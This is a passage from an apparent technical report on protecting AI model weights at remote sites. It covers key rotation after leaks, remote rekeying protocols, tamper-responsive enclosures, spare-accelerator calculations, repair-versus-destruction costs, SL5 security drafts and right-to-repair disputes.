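| Suspected leak | Replace if it may have leaked; otherwise re-wrap | Re-encrypt if the data key may have leaked | Replace if its private key may have leaked | Retire if the leaked secret is in fuses and the chip can't add a new one |
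| Broken algorithm | Replace if an attacker could now recover it; otherwise re-wrap with a sound algorithm | Re-encrypt if the cipher is broken or the data key is exposed | Reissue with a sound algorithm | Retire if its permanent code can't check the new algorithm |

After a suspected leak, the owner first has to work out which key an attacker could have. A server running the model holds the data key in memory, so if someone may have read that memory, the owner should assume the data key leaked. The same applies if a wrapping key leaked and the attacker could have copied the wrapped data key, which is often stored next to the model file.

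### The cost for 1,000 sites

Suppose a developer has a 2-terabyte model at 1,000 sites, each with one server, its own wrapping key and a 1 Gbit/s connection.

- Re-wrapping sends each site about 300 bytes: the wrapped key, some identifiers and a signature. For all sites, that is 300 KB.
- Re-encrypting on site takes 2,000 GB ÷ 5 GB/s = 400 seconds, or nearly 7 minutes. If the drive shares that speed between reading and writing, it takes twice as long.
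- Sending a newly encrypted file takes 16,000 Gbit ÷ 1 Gbit/s = 16,000 seconds, or 4.4 hours. The developer has to send 2 petabytes in total, which takes 44 hours if its own connection carries 100 Gbit/s.

Re-encrypting on site is much faster, but the developer has to trust each site to do it and to delete the old file. With either method, the developer should first cut off the machine that leaked the key, because otherwise the new key may leak in the same way.

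| Action | What it stops | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|
| Re-wrap the data key | Use of the old wrapping key on new wrapped copies | A leaked data key, or an old wrapped copy held by someone who also gets the old wrapping key |
| Re-encrypt the weights | Use of a leaked data key on files stolen later | Old encrypted files that an attacker kept |
| Replace a device's identity | New key requests under the old identity | Keys that the device, or someone impersonating it, already received |
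| Retire the hardware | Further reliance on a secret the owner can't change | The same |

Re-encryption is still worth doing when the developer can't reach some old files, because an attacker with the data key may not have a copy of the file yet. The developer can also reduce the risk in advance by giving each site a different data key, so that a key leaked from one site can't decrypt a drive stolen from another. Encrypting 1,000 separate copies would take one processor core about 40 hours at the 13.9 GB/s that Asad and Grunseid reported. The main drawback is that sites can no longer download the same file from a shared cache. Separate keys also don't limit the damage once a thief has a matching key and file, because every copy contains the whole model.

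### A remote change, step by step

1. **Authenticate the device.** The key service checks the device's attestation report and looks up its identity on the approved list. The device checks the service's signature too, so that an impostor can't give it a key.
2. **Prove freshness.** The service sends a random number, and the device includes it in a signed report with a temporary public key.
3. **Deliver the key.** The service encrypts the new key to that public key and attaches a version number.
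4. **Confirm use.** The device opens a file with the new key and returns a value that it could calculate only with that key and a second random number.
5. **Revoke the old key.** The service refuses further requests to use it and destroys its copies.
6. **Prevent rollback.** The service and the device both record the new version as the minimum they will accept.

In a routine key change, the owner has to confirm that the site has received the new key before revoking the old one, or a failed delivery will lock the site out. After a leak, the owner may prefer to revoke the old key immediately and risk a lockout rather than let the site keep accepting a stolen key.

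L.O.C.K., the key-management design for self-encrypting drives, has a version of steps 3 and 4. According to OCP (2025), to change its access key, a remote party encrypts the current key and the new one in a single message. The drive's key block uses the current key to decrypt the multi-party key, then re-encrypts it under the new one. Someone who knows only one of the two access keys can't make the change.

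To test the result, the remote party sends the new access key with a random number. The block checks that the access key opens the stored multi-party key, and returns a hash of the access key, the random number and the multi-party key's label. The server that relays the messages can't fake this answer because it doesn't have the access key. But the test doesn't prove that the drive's firmware erased the old encrypted copy. The multi-party key also stays the same, so this method is a form of re-wrapping and has the same limits.

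A fresh report shows what firmware a device is running, but not whether flawed firmware ran on it earlier. Caliptra can update its firmware without a restart, so it keeps a cumulative record of the firmware it has run as well as a record of the current version. Suppose version B has a flaw that version C fixes. CHIPS Alliance explains that a remote checker can tell whether a chip went straight from version A to C or ran B in between, because B can't erase its own entry from the cumulative record. The key service can then require a full power cycle before it sends a new key to a chip that ran B.

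### Radios and payment terminals

Military radio networks have used over-the-air rekeying for decades. Each radio has a traffic key, which encrypts speech, and a key-encryption key, which someone usually loads by cable from a handheld device. To change the traffic key, the network's controller encrypts a new one under the key-encryption key and transmits it.

If an enemy captures a radio, the controller can leave it out of the next key change, provided each radio has its own key-encryption key. If all the radios share one, the captured radio can also decrypt the new traffic key, and someone has to reload the others by hand. A model developer should give each site its own wrapping key for the same reason.

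Rekeying can also fail in ordinary use. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania reported in 2011 that US federal agents, whose radios used a similar system, sometimes spoke without encryption because one member of a group lacked the current key. An AI server that misses a key change should stop, and must not fall back to an unencrypted copy of the model.

Changing the traffic key does more for radios than changing the data key does for weights. A stolen traffic key reveals only the conversations it encrypted, so a new key protects later ones. The weights stay the same after every key change, so anyone with an old key and a copy of the weights encrypted with it can still read them all. Frequent re-encryption therefore brings little benefit when there is no sign of a leak.

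Payment terminals offer a closer precedent, because they sit on customers' premises and banks don't trust everyone who handles them. Staff used to load their first keys by hand in a secure room. TR-34, a technical report from the US financial standards committee X9, describes how to do this remotely:

1. The terminal and the key server exchange certificates that an authority both trust has signed. The terminal then binds itself to that server and accepts keys from no other.
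2. The terminal sends a random number.
3. The server encrypts a symmetric key so that only this terminal can decrypt it, and signs the message together with the random number.
4. The terminal checks the signature and the number, then installs the key. The server can send later keys encrypted under this one.

A one-way variant of TR-34 replaces the random number with a timestamp, which suits a site that can receive a file but can't reply. The terminal must store the latest timestamp it accepted, or an attacker could replay an old message. TR-34 also covers moving a terminal to a different key server, which the old server or a higher authority must sign for. A developer needs a similar procedure for when a site changes hands or the key service has to move.

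The order of messages in TR-34 is a good model for AI servers, but TR-34's original method relies on RSA, a public-key algorithm that a large quantum computer could break. A new system should use the same steps with quantum-resistant algorithms.

### Interrupted updates and offline sites

During re-wrapping, the site should store the new wrapped key beside the old one, test it, and only then delete the old one, so that it still has a working copy if power fails. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 sites confirm the change within an hour. If each site has its own wrapping key, the owner can destroy 990 old keys immediately and keep the other ten until those sites respond. If all the sites share one wrapping key, the owner has to keep the old one for every site or lock out the ten.

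An interrupted re-encryption is harder to recover from. The simplest protection is to keep the old file until the new one is complete, but this takes 4 terabytes of space. The server can instead re-encrypt the file in blocks and record each finished one. With 1 GB blocks, it repeats at most 0.2 seconds of work after a crash, but it needs both the old and new data keys until the last block is done.

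A corrupted key can cause more damage than a missing one. When a drive calculates its media key from other keys, a single flipped bit in an input produces a different media key with no error message, and the drive could then write data that nobody can read later. L.O.C.K. therefore lets the drive store a checksum of the media key the first time it calculates it. OCP specifies that the key block must refuse to load a key that doesn't match the checksum.

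A site that was offline for several key changes needs only the latest key, as long as it can still recognise the key service. It may be unable to do so if the service's signing key has changed. Richardson (2025), in *A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys*, describes the same problem with the root key that secures internet names. That key is due to change about every three years, and a device that has been switched off for many years may be unable to verify the names it needs in order to download the new one.

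The owner can sign each new verification key with the previous one, so that a returning device can follow the chain to the current key. This doesn't work if the previous signing key leaked, because the thief can extend the chain too. To recover from this, each device should carry the public half of a separate, unused recovery key from the start, with the private half kept offline. Without a recovery key, someone has to visit the device to change its verification key.

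### Leases, and keys that depend on firmware

A lease, like the renewable permission in OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, lets a machine keep a key only until a set time. If machines renew a 24-hour lease every 12 hours, a site can keep running through a 12-hour outage of the key service, and a properly working machine stops within 24 hours after the owner cuts it off. The 1,000 sites make 2,000 renewals a day, which is a light load. A vehicle may need a lease of several weeks, and a stolen one could run the model for that long.

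The TEE can count running time itself and require a new key release after every restart, so that an operator can't extend the lease by turning back the clock. But a lease can't remove a key from an attacker who has already copied it out of memory.

Keys that depend on firmware versions need preparation before an update because, as with certificate deactivation, the new firmware gives the chip a different key. On Caliptra, even a restart can change the key. If another component in the chip was updated from version A to B to C without a restart, its recorded history is A, B, C. After the next power cycle the history is only C, so the chip derives a different key and can't unseal the old secret.

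CHIPS Alliance describes a remedy in which the chip, before the power cycle, calculates the public key it will have with the history C, and the server seals the secret to that key. The chip can't predict the key for a version of Caliptra's own firmware that it isn't running yet, so it has to switch to the new version before the secret is resealed, and only then restart. An owner who gets the order wrong on 1,000 machines will need a new key release or a recovery key for each one.

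### Revocation and rollback limits in the chip

Certificates for Caliptra's factory and local identities are valid until the end of 9999, so an owner can't wait for them to expire. CHIPS Alliance provides no general service for revoking the local ones. It advises owners to keep a list of the local identities they accept, or to revoke a certificate authority further up the chain. The list is better for repairs because an owner can remove one chip without affecting the others that depend on the same authority.

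Fuses limit how often a vendor can replace the keys that sign firmware. Caliptra accepts up to four elliptic-curve keys from the vendor, and the vendor revokes one by having each chip blow a fuse. After three revocations, the vendor has only one key left.

Rollback protection uses fuses too. Each firmware release has a security version number, and the chip refuses any release whose number is lower than a counter in its fuses, even if the signature is valid. The counter has at least 64 steps, so a vendor that raised it every month could run out in a little over five years. The owner should raise it only for security fixes, and only after the new firmware has worked on that machine, because a chip with a raised counter can't go back to the old version. Some manufacturers disable this counter and rely on another component to block old firmware. Caliptra's attestation includes whether the counter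 is disabled, so a key service can check.

### When an algorithm breaks

If an algorithm is broken, its role determines what the owner has to replace. A broken cipher exposes the weights directly, so the owner would have to re-encrypt every file. Nothing public suggests that AES-256, the usual choice for encrypting weights, is close to being broken. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports a better attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling, but the attack affects no system in use. According to UA.News' *NSA outlines six steps for post-quantum cryptography transition*, the US National Security Agency keeps AES-256 on its list of algorithms approved for the threats of the coming decades.

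The public-key algorithms that deliver keys and sign firmware are more vulnerable, because a large quantum computer could break the most widely used ones. Their replacements, known as post-quantum algorithms, include ML-KEM for delivering keys and ML-DSA for signatures, and they need longer messages. An ML-DSA-87 signature takes 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for the elliptic-curve signature that Caliptra uses. Using both ML-DSA-87 and ML-KEM-1024 increases the 300-byte message to each site to about 6.5 KB, which is still negligible.

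Keys stored in hardware are harder to change. The public key that checks a device's first startup code is usually in fuses inside the processor, and Richardson notes that nobody can change it without replacing the device. A manufacturer that loses control of its update-signing key may have to recall every unit. If the startup code in permanent memory can check only elliptic-curve signatures, a software update can't change that, and anyone who learns to forge those signatures can install their own firmware.

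Among newer designs, Caliptra 2.0 added the option to check firmware with an ML-DSA signature alongside the elliptic-curve one, and it signs its identity certificates with both. CHIPS Alliance (2025) released version 2.1 in October 2025, with hardware for both ML-DSA and ML-KEM and protection against attackers who measure a chip's power use or timing. It also includes L.O.C.K., which can receive access keys through ML-KEM, an elliptic curve, or a combination of the two that stays secure as long as either algorithm does.

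These are designs for chip makers, so a chip built with an older version can't get the new hardware through a download. Buyers should ask which version a product contains and which signatures its startup code requires. If the startup code accepts the old signature alone, the new signature adds no protection.

The National Security Agency made a similar point on 2 December 2026. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes its warning that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could "require costly hardware replacement". According to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*, the agency's steps are to set up new roots of trust, reissue certificates, sign firmware again, isolate systems that can't be upgraded, and switch off the old settings afterwards. If the old settings stayed on, an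 attacker could make a machine use the broken algorithm.

Under US policy, new commercial equipment for national security systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, and older systems that can't support them must be retired by 2030, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*. These deadlines don't bind private AI developers. But a server bought now and kept for five years will still be running at the end of 2031, so its root of trust should already support the new algorithms.

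### The announcement of December 2026

In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement about weaknesses that their researchers had separately found while testing unreleased models. It leaves out most of what an owner would need to decide which keys to change:

| Question | What the companies disclosed |
|---|---|
| What is weak? | Some of the cryptography that protects the internet; the fault is in the underlying mathematics |
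| Which algorithms and key lengths? | Nothing |
| What would an attack cost, and would it need a quantum computer? | Nothing |
| Are NIST's post-quantum standards affected? | No |
| Is there an immediate threat to the public? | No |
| Is encrypted data that someone copied earlier at risk? | Nothing |
| When will the companies move their own systems? | By the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier |

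The weakness is probably in public-key cryptography, because the companies recommend moving to the post-quantum standards, which replace public-key algorithms and would not fix a broken AES. This is an inference, so an owner shouldn't treat any particular algorithm as broken or safe because of it. The chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*, confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use.

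ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* reports that three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), jointly saw no "immediate and widespread threat", while the NSA alone called the threat "significant". Both can be true for model weights, because an attacker may be willing to wait years to read them.

The announcement is separate from Anthropic's November papers on lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Those papers describe a theoretical quantum attack. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, one of the cryptographers who assessed the attack, says in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. He still recommends using the highest security level a system can support and combining algorithms that rely on different mathematics. Caliptra's firmware checks allow for this because they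 can use LMS, a hash-based signature method, in place of ML-DSA.

### Drives that left before the change

The owner cannot remotely change a drive that left the site two years ago. If a public-key algorithm is later broken, whether a thief could read the drive depends on how its key was protected when it left.

Suppose the drive holds the encrypted model file and the data key D, wrapped under W1, which the owner has since destroyed. Both layers use AES, so the drive alone doesn't reveal the weights. But each time the server started, the key service sent it D over the network, encrypted to a temporary public key. Someone who recorded one of those messages and can now break the public-key algorithm can recover D without W1. Sending the message over an ordinary encrypted connection doesn't help if that connection relied on the same algorithm. An attacker who has both the drive and the recording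 is likely to be a state or a well-placed insider.

A disk that unlocks over the network with Tang is more exposed, because the thief needs no recording. Anyone who can break the elliptic curve can calculate the disk's key from the data on the drive, even after the owner has destroyed the Tang server's secret. A model file separately encrypted under D would stay protected, but the logs, passwords and any decrypted copies on the disk would not.

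Owners can limit the damage by listing the drives that have left, with the model on each and the method that protected its key. They should change any passwords on those drives and destroy failed drives still in storage before anyone takes them. Drives already in someone else's hands are protected only by the chance that the model may be obsolete by the time anyone can read it. New key deliveries should combine ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve key exchange as soon as the hardware allows, because a key delivery recorded today could expose a drive that leaves next year.

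## Choosing what to repair, seal or destroy

Every repair requires erasing the machine, watching the technician, admitting the new part and sometimes changing keys. An owner can avoid much of this work by sealing machines so that nobody opens them, or by destroying failed parts instead of returning them. Both options use up more hardware, so the choice depends on how often parts fail, what they cost and what a thief could get from them.

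### Where to draw the boundary

A sealed enclosure can surround anything from one chip to a whole building. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares these options. It is mainly about hardware that lets AI developers prove how they use their accelerators, but the same enclosures could stop a technician from reaching a model's weights. The failure figures in this table assume that each accelerator has a 5 per cent chance of failing in a year.

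| Boundary | What stays outside it | Chance that an accelerator inside fails within a year | Effect on repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip, with its memory | Everything that leaves the chip | 5% | Technicians can replace all other parts without breaking the seal |
| Board of eight accelerators | Main processors, host memory and its slots | 34% | One bad chip breaks the seal or condemns the whole board |
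| Server tray | Links to other servers | 34%, plus failures of everything else in the tray | Most repairs break the seal |
| Rack of 72 accelerators | Links to other racks | 97.5% | The seal rarely lasts a year without spares |
| Building | Links to other sites | Practically certain | Technicians work inside the boundary, so the owner has to vet or escort them |

Small enclosures are the hardest to build because they must fit closely around a particular chip and still let its heat out. Petrie and Aarne expect large ones to be quicker to design and install, especially if they match standard tray or rack sizes. But breaking into one large enclosure exposes every accelerator inside, and a larger surface has more room for flaws. An attacker would probably need laboratory equipment, such as a focused ion beam machine, to get past an enclosure around a single chip.

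Sealing only the accelerator board can leave the data key exposed. The key usually passes through the main processor's memory on its way to the model, and someone could fit an interposer in the memory slots without touching the board. A seal that covers both the accelerators and the memory slots must enclose at least the server tray. Parts that never hold readable data can stay outside the seal, where any technician can replace them. These include power supplies, cooling pumps and drives that store only the encrypted model.

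### Detecting a break-in

A tamper-evident enclosure shows afterwards that someone opened it. Petrie and Aarne suggest using the kinds of seals and round-the-clock cameras that monitor nuclear material. These need no self-destruct mechanism and probably no battery. Tamper evidence deters a technician who expects an inspection, but it can't recover a stolen model, and some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated.

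A tamper-responsive enclosure wipes the keys and data during a break-in. A fine conductor runs back and forth through its walls, and a circuit measures the conductor's resistance or capacitance. Drilling or cutting changes the measurement, which triggers the wipe. Petrie and Aarne give the speed of an H100's memory as about 3 terabytes per second, so overwriting weights that fill its 80 GB would take around 27 milliseconds, if the chip still has power and the attacker hasn't stopped the overwrite.

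Another design calculates the secret key from the electrical properties of the enclosure wall, which differ slightly from one enclosure to the next. Damage to the wall changes these properties, so nobody can calculate the key again. This design needs no battery, but the calculation may take seconds, so Petrie and Aarne would pair it with sensors that respond in milliseconds.

**Cooling** is harder than for the small security modules that have used such enclosures for decades, because a B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. If the sealed wall lies between the chip and its cooler, it must be very thin and conduct heat well. If the cooler is inside the enclosure, air could carry the heat out through a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path for a probe. With liquid cooling, a closed loop inside could pass its heat to a second loop outside, which technicians could service without breaking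 the seal.

**Batteries** keep the sensors working when the machine has no power, for example during shipping. The safe choice is for the machine to wipe its keys before the battery runs out, because otherwise a thief could simply wait for the sensors to lose power. An owner who forgets to change the battery will also lose the keys, so a sealed machine should never hold the only copy of anything.

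**False alarms** need to be rare. Suppose an owner has 1,000 sealed trays and each raises a false alarm once in 100 years. The owner would get ten false alarms a year, and if a real attack comes once a decade, staff will investigate 100 false alarms for each real one. Wiping keys does no lasting damage, since the key service can release them again. But the owner can't simply restart the machine, because the alarm may have been real. Petrie and Aarne also discuss capacitors that burn out the chip, in which case each false alarm would destroy an accelerator. These capacitors are meant to prevent later misuse of the hardware, so an owner who only wants to protect weights doesn't need them.

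Nobody sells an accelerator enclosure with a long public record of resisting attack. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four devices on the market had the highest physical security rating under the US standard FIPS 140, all made by IBM or Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken these four, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

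### How often a sealed unit has to be opened

If each accelerator fails in a given year with probability p, and failures are independent, a unit of n accelerators has no failures with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 5 per cent:

- for 8 accelerators, 1 − 0.95⁸ = 34 per cent
- for 72 accelerators, 1 − 0.95⁷² = 97.5 per cent

The 5 per cent figure is an illustration. The estimate based on Meta's interruptions is 0.7 to 3.3 per cent a year for accelerators, but a sealed rack contains many other parts that can fail.

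Owners can seal in spare accelerators and let software switch to them, much as a solid-state drive replaces worn-out memory. To keep 72 accelerators working with s spares, the unit must have no more than s failures among its 72 + s accelerators. The chance of this is the sum, for k from 0 to s, of

C(72 + s, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁷²⁺ˢ⁻ᵏ

where C(72 + s, k) is the number of ways to choose which k accelerators fail. Six spares give 90.5 per cent and seven give 95.6 per cent, so the owner needs seven spares to avoid opening the rack in 95 per cent of years. To leave it closed for three years with the same confidence takes 18.

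Larger units need fewer spares for their size. A sealed group of eight needs two spares to reach 95 per cent, so nine such groups need 18, compared with seven for a single rack of 72. This advantage of sealing a whole rack partly makes up for the larger number of accelerators that one break-in exposes.

Spare accelerators work only if the rest of the machine can route around a dead one. Petrie and Aarne expect this to be simpler in Nvidia's NVL72 rack, where the accelerators connect through central switches, than in Google's TPU systems. TPUs form a grid in which each chip passes data to its neighbours, so one dead chip disrupts routes between the others.

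The calculation also assumes that unused spares fail as often as working accelerators and that one failure doesn't make another more likely, but a coolant leak or a bad production batch could disable many at once. A 2 per cent chance each year of a fault that stops the whole rack would lower the 95.6 per cent to 93.7, and adding accelerators wouldn't raise it much.

### Four policies

| Policy | Best case | Main cost |
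|---|---|---|
| Outsiders repair the part after erasure | An expensive part that holds nothing readable without power | Any secret that the erasure missed, and a full admission check if the part returns |
| Vetted staff repair it on site | A large site with enough failures to keep the staff busy | Salaries, test equipment and the risk of a dishonest insider |
| Sealed units with spares | A site where the owner can't control who opens the machine | Extra accelerators, enclosures and false alarms |
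| Destruction of every failed part | Cheap parts that store data | New parts, with no warranty credit or fault analysis |

An owner can use several of these in one server. The yearly cost of each is roughly:

cost = F × (R + hD + qL) + S

- F is the number of failures a year, or the number of parts times the failure rate.
- R is the price of the repair or replacement.
- h is the downtime in hours, and D is the cost of an hour.
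- q is the chance that handling one failed part leads to theft of the model, and L is the loss if it does.
- S is the standing cost, such as staff or sealed-in spares.

Suppose that a new accelerator costs $40,000 and an outside repair costs $5,000. These prices and the other costs below are invented. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts each frontier developer's spending at hundreds of millions of dollars or more. With that as a starting point, this example uses $500 million for L. If the owner keeps replacements in stock, downtime is the same under either policy, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

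Destroying the accelerator costs $35,000 more than repairing it, which is worth paying if it prevents a larger expected loss. For that, q must be above 35,000 ÷ 500,000,000, or about one in 14,000. The last column below uses the earlier invented rate of one attempt per thousand removed parts.

| Failed part | Extra cost of destroying it | Destroy it if the chance of theft is above | Share of attempts that would have to succeed |
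|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | $1,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 0.2% |
| Accelerator | $35,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 7% |
| Board of eight accelerators | $300,000 | 1 in 1,700 | 60% |

Nearly every attempt to recover a readable model from an unerased drive would succeed, so the owner should destroy the drive. An accelerator that has been without power for a week is very unlikely to yield a model as often as 7 per cent of the time, even given the uncertainty about how its memory fades. The owner should remove it from the approved list and then send it back for repair. The case for repairing a whole board is even stronger. If the model is worth $5 million, as one made for a vehicle might be, destroying an accelerator pays only if the chance of theft is above one in 143.

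Downtime can change these thresholds. If the owner has no spare in stock, a server that earns $32 an hour might sit idle for two weeks awaiting a repaired part, rather than a day awaiting a new one. That delay adds about $10,000 to the cost of outside repair and lowers the accelerator's threshold to one in 20,000.

On-site repair has a high fixed cost but a low cost per part. If staff and equipment cost $2 million a year and each repair costs the same $5,000, the team saves $35,000 per accelerator compared with destruction and pays for itself at about 57 accelerators a year. At the earlier estimate of 53 to 265 accelerator replacements a year per 1,000 servers, that takes a fleet of about 200 to 1,100 servers, so a customer with ten couldn't justify such a team.

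Sealing a rack of 72 accelerators for three years takes 18 spares, or $720,000. Replacing accelerators as they fail would take about 72 × 5% × 3 = 10.8, or $432,000. The sealed rack costs $288,000 more, before counting the enclosure, but avoids nearly 11 visits, which works out to $27,000 per visit. Sealing is therefore worth the money if each visit has more than about a one in 19,000 chance of leading to theft. The main danger here is what a visitor could read or leave behind in the machine, which erasing the removed part doesn't address. The risk may well be below one in 19,000 for an escorted technician in the developer's own building, but probably isn't for a stranger at a customer's site.

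### What Security Level 5 asks for

The calculation is least useful against a state, because nobody knows q and the loss may not be only financial. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, sets requirements instead. Its goal is for AI companies to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029.

The draft puts every system that can read the weights into an isolated network, called a Weight Enclave, within a single building. The accelerators there must control access to their own memory, encrypt the links between chips and accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer. Tamper protection must cover every place where data exists in plaintext, including the circuits that do the calculations. The owner inspects important hardware before using it and periodically afterwards, with methods such as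 X-rays and electrical tests.

Only people with the highest of five clearance levels may enter the area unescorted, and at least two of them must be there at all times. Someone with that clearance must escort a vendor's technician continuously, and someone logs everything the technician does. The company vets people itself and repeats the vetting every 13 months for those at the top level.

The rules would also change how staff diagnose faults. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive programming inside the enclave and require the owner to test and sign all code first. An engineer therefore can't write a quick test while working on a failing accelerator, so the owner needs to have signed diagnostic programs ready. The draft also limits how much data can leave the enclave over the network, so that stealing the weights would take too long. Larger transfers have to go on encrypted physical media,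 which adds drives that the owner must track and eventually destroy.

Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether suitable accelerators will be available in time, and they doubt that a private company can vet people well enough without government help. Their draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, and it has no section on maintenance or erasing storage media. The complete version is supposed to build on existing US government rules. FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, includes maintenance controls from NIST's catalogue, but the owner still has to work out how to return a tamper-protected accelerator that has failed.

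RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach, but it now holds that a data centre at this level can be built with proven technology if it only runs finished models. Its design divides the system into strictly separated parts, joined by data diodes, which carry data in only one direction. It also uses mathematical proofs to check the most important components. The design requires fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. RAND acknowledges that these restrictions rule out most general uses and recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

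The two proposals differ partly in where they put the protection. Thiergart and colleagues rely heavily on the accelerator, which takes chip makers years to change, while RAND's design relies more on the facility around it. RAND's design is therefore quicker to build, but the people who enter the facility account for more of the risk.

Letting people in less often can reduce that risk. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes a secure AI data centre with minimal on-site staff, restricted physical inputs and custom hardware, where users accept delays and downtime. Such a site could leave failed accelerators switched off until a single supervised repair visit each quarter. At the same 5 per cent yearly failure rate, a rack of 72 would need only three spares to keep running between visits in 95 per cent of quarters.

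Few owners need to go this far. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) describes 262 controls against organised crime and insiders, designed for an organisation to put in place over 6 to 12 months.

### The case against locked-down hardware

Sealing and destruction waste working equipment. If owners destroy a whole board of eight accelerators whenever one fails, they would lose 1,855 working accelerators each year under the high estimate of 265 faults per 1,000 servers. A sealed rack wastes less, since the owner can open it at the end of its service, erase it and reuse the surviving accelerators. This works only if the tamper response wipes keys without burning out chips.

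Locked hardware also makes the owner depend on whoever can unlock it. O'Gara and colleagues describe a supply chain dominated by a few companies, with Nvidia designing the chips and TSMC making them. Thiergart and colleagues call for several suppliers of critical parts but accept that the market may not offer them. Owners depend on suppliers for the building's equipment too, and TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports a warning that China could delay the generators and transformers needed to restart a damaged data centre.

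Repair advocates object most strongly to parts pairing, in which software ties a part to one machine, so even a genuine replacement doesn't work properly until the manufacturer approves it. The manufacturer can then decide who does repairs, what they charge and when support ends. iFixit's *A New Colorado Bill Could Blow a Hole in the Nation’s Strongest* similarly argues that control of parts, diagnostics and firmware protects the service monopoly of Cisco, the network equipment maker.

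In 2026, Colorado debated limiting the right to repair business hardware. State law gives people the right to repair digital electronic equipment, which could include equipment in critical infrastructure. *Exempt Critical Infrastructure from Right to Repair* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) summarises a bill that would have exempted information technology used in such infrastructure. According to Thubron, in *Colorado's landmark right-to-repair law faces pushback from tech giants*, opponents feared that the exemption could cover ordinary servers and routers. They also argued that waiting for a manufacturer can keep a critical system out of action for longer.

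Colorado's Senate passed the bill by 22 votes to 13 (Colorado General Assembly, *Floor Vote*, 2026), but in May Techdirt's *Tech Companies Fail To Kill Colorado’s ‘Right To Repair’ Law* (2026) reported that the effort appeared to have failed. The first lawsuits under the law followed. Bode, who writes for Techdirt, reports that one of the three companies sued is Toast, which supplies payment systems to restaurants. The case involves card readers, which, like AI servers, hold secret keys.

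### Which protections need the vendor

Manufacturers say that open repair helps attackers. IBM and Cisco supported the exemption from Colorado's right-to-repair protections, according to KUNC's *State lawmakers stand up for Colorado's landmark right to repair consumer protections* (2026). Representative Anthony Hartsook, a sponsor of the exemption bill, argued that adversaries who learn how to fix a system can work out how to break into it.

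For model weights, this argument is right about some protections and wrong about others. In the table, "owner" means whoever owns the weights.

| Protection | Vendor's approval | Owner's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that a chip is genuine | Once, when the vendor certifies its key | Not needed |
| Firmware signatures | For every release | Optional second signature on some devices |
| Adding a processor to an existing Intel platform | Every time | Needed before the server gets keys |
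| Deep debugging of a production chip | Every time | Needed on some designs |
| Admitting a part to a particular machine | Not needed | Every time |
| Releasing the model's key | Not needed | Every time, usually through automatic rules |
| Encrypting and erasing drives | Not needed, if the drive works as designed | Needed |
| Parts pairing of memory, fans or power supplies | Every time | Not needed |

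The vendor has to vouch for a chip because only the vendor was there when it was made. It also has to sign the firmware, because anyone who could install their own firmware could turn off the other protections. Neither role is a reason for the vendor to decide which of the owner's servers a genuine chip goes into. The owner decides that with an approved list, which the key service uses when it checks a machine.

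Attestation can make a server depend on the vendor at every restart. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes an online NVIDIA service that compares each accelerator's report with reference values. If the service is down, or NVIDIA stops supporting the chip, a working server may fail to get its key. Petrie and Aarne note that NVIDIA also supports offline checks. An owner who needs to keep old hardware running should set up these checks and keep copies of the certificates and reference values.

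Parts pairing does little to protect the weights. A fan has no access to them, and pairing a memory module by its serial number wouldn't stop an interposer, which can pass on the genuine module's number. Pairing may deter theft or keep out badly made parts, but those are different aims, and an owner can pursue them by inspecting parts on arrival.

When a server is on a customer's premises, the customer owns the machine and the developer owns the weights. A right to repair the machine doesn't have to include a right to the model. The customer can hire any technician and install any part that works, and the developer can withhold the data key until it has inspected the result. Until then, the customer has a working server without the developer's model, which is much less restrictive than preventing the server from starting.

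Hartsook's point about secrecy is stronger for enclosures than for encryption. The designs of Caliptra and L.O.C.K. are public, and their security depends on keys. Makers of tamper-responsive enclosures publish little about their sensors, and Petrie and Aarne observe that physical security favours the attacker more than cryptography does. A repair manual that shows where the sensor wires run could help a thief avoid them. Manufacturers could reasonably omit those pages and publish the rest, along with diagnostic tools that need a fresh signature for each device.
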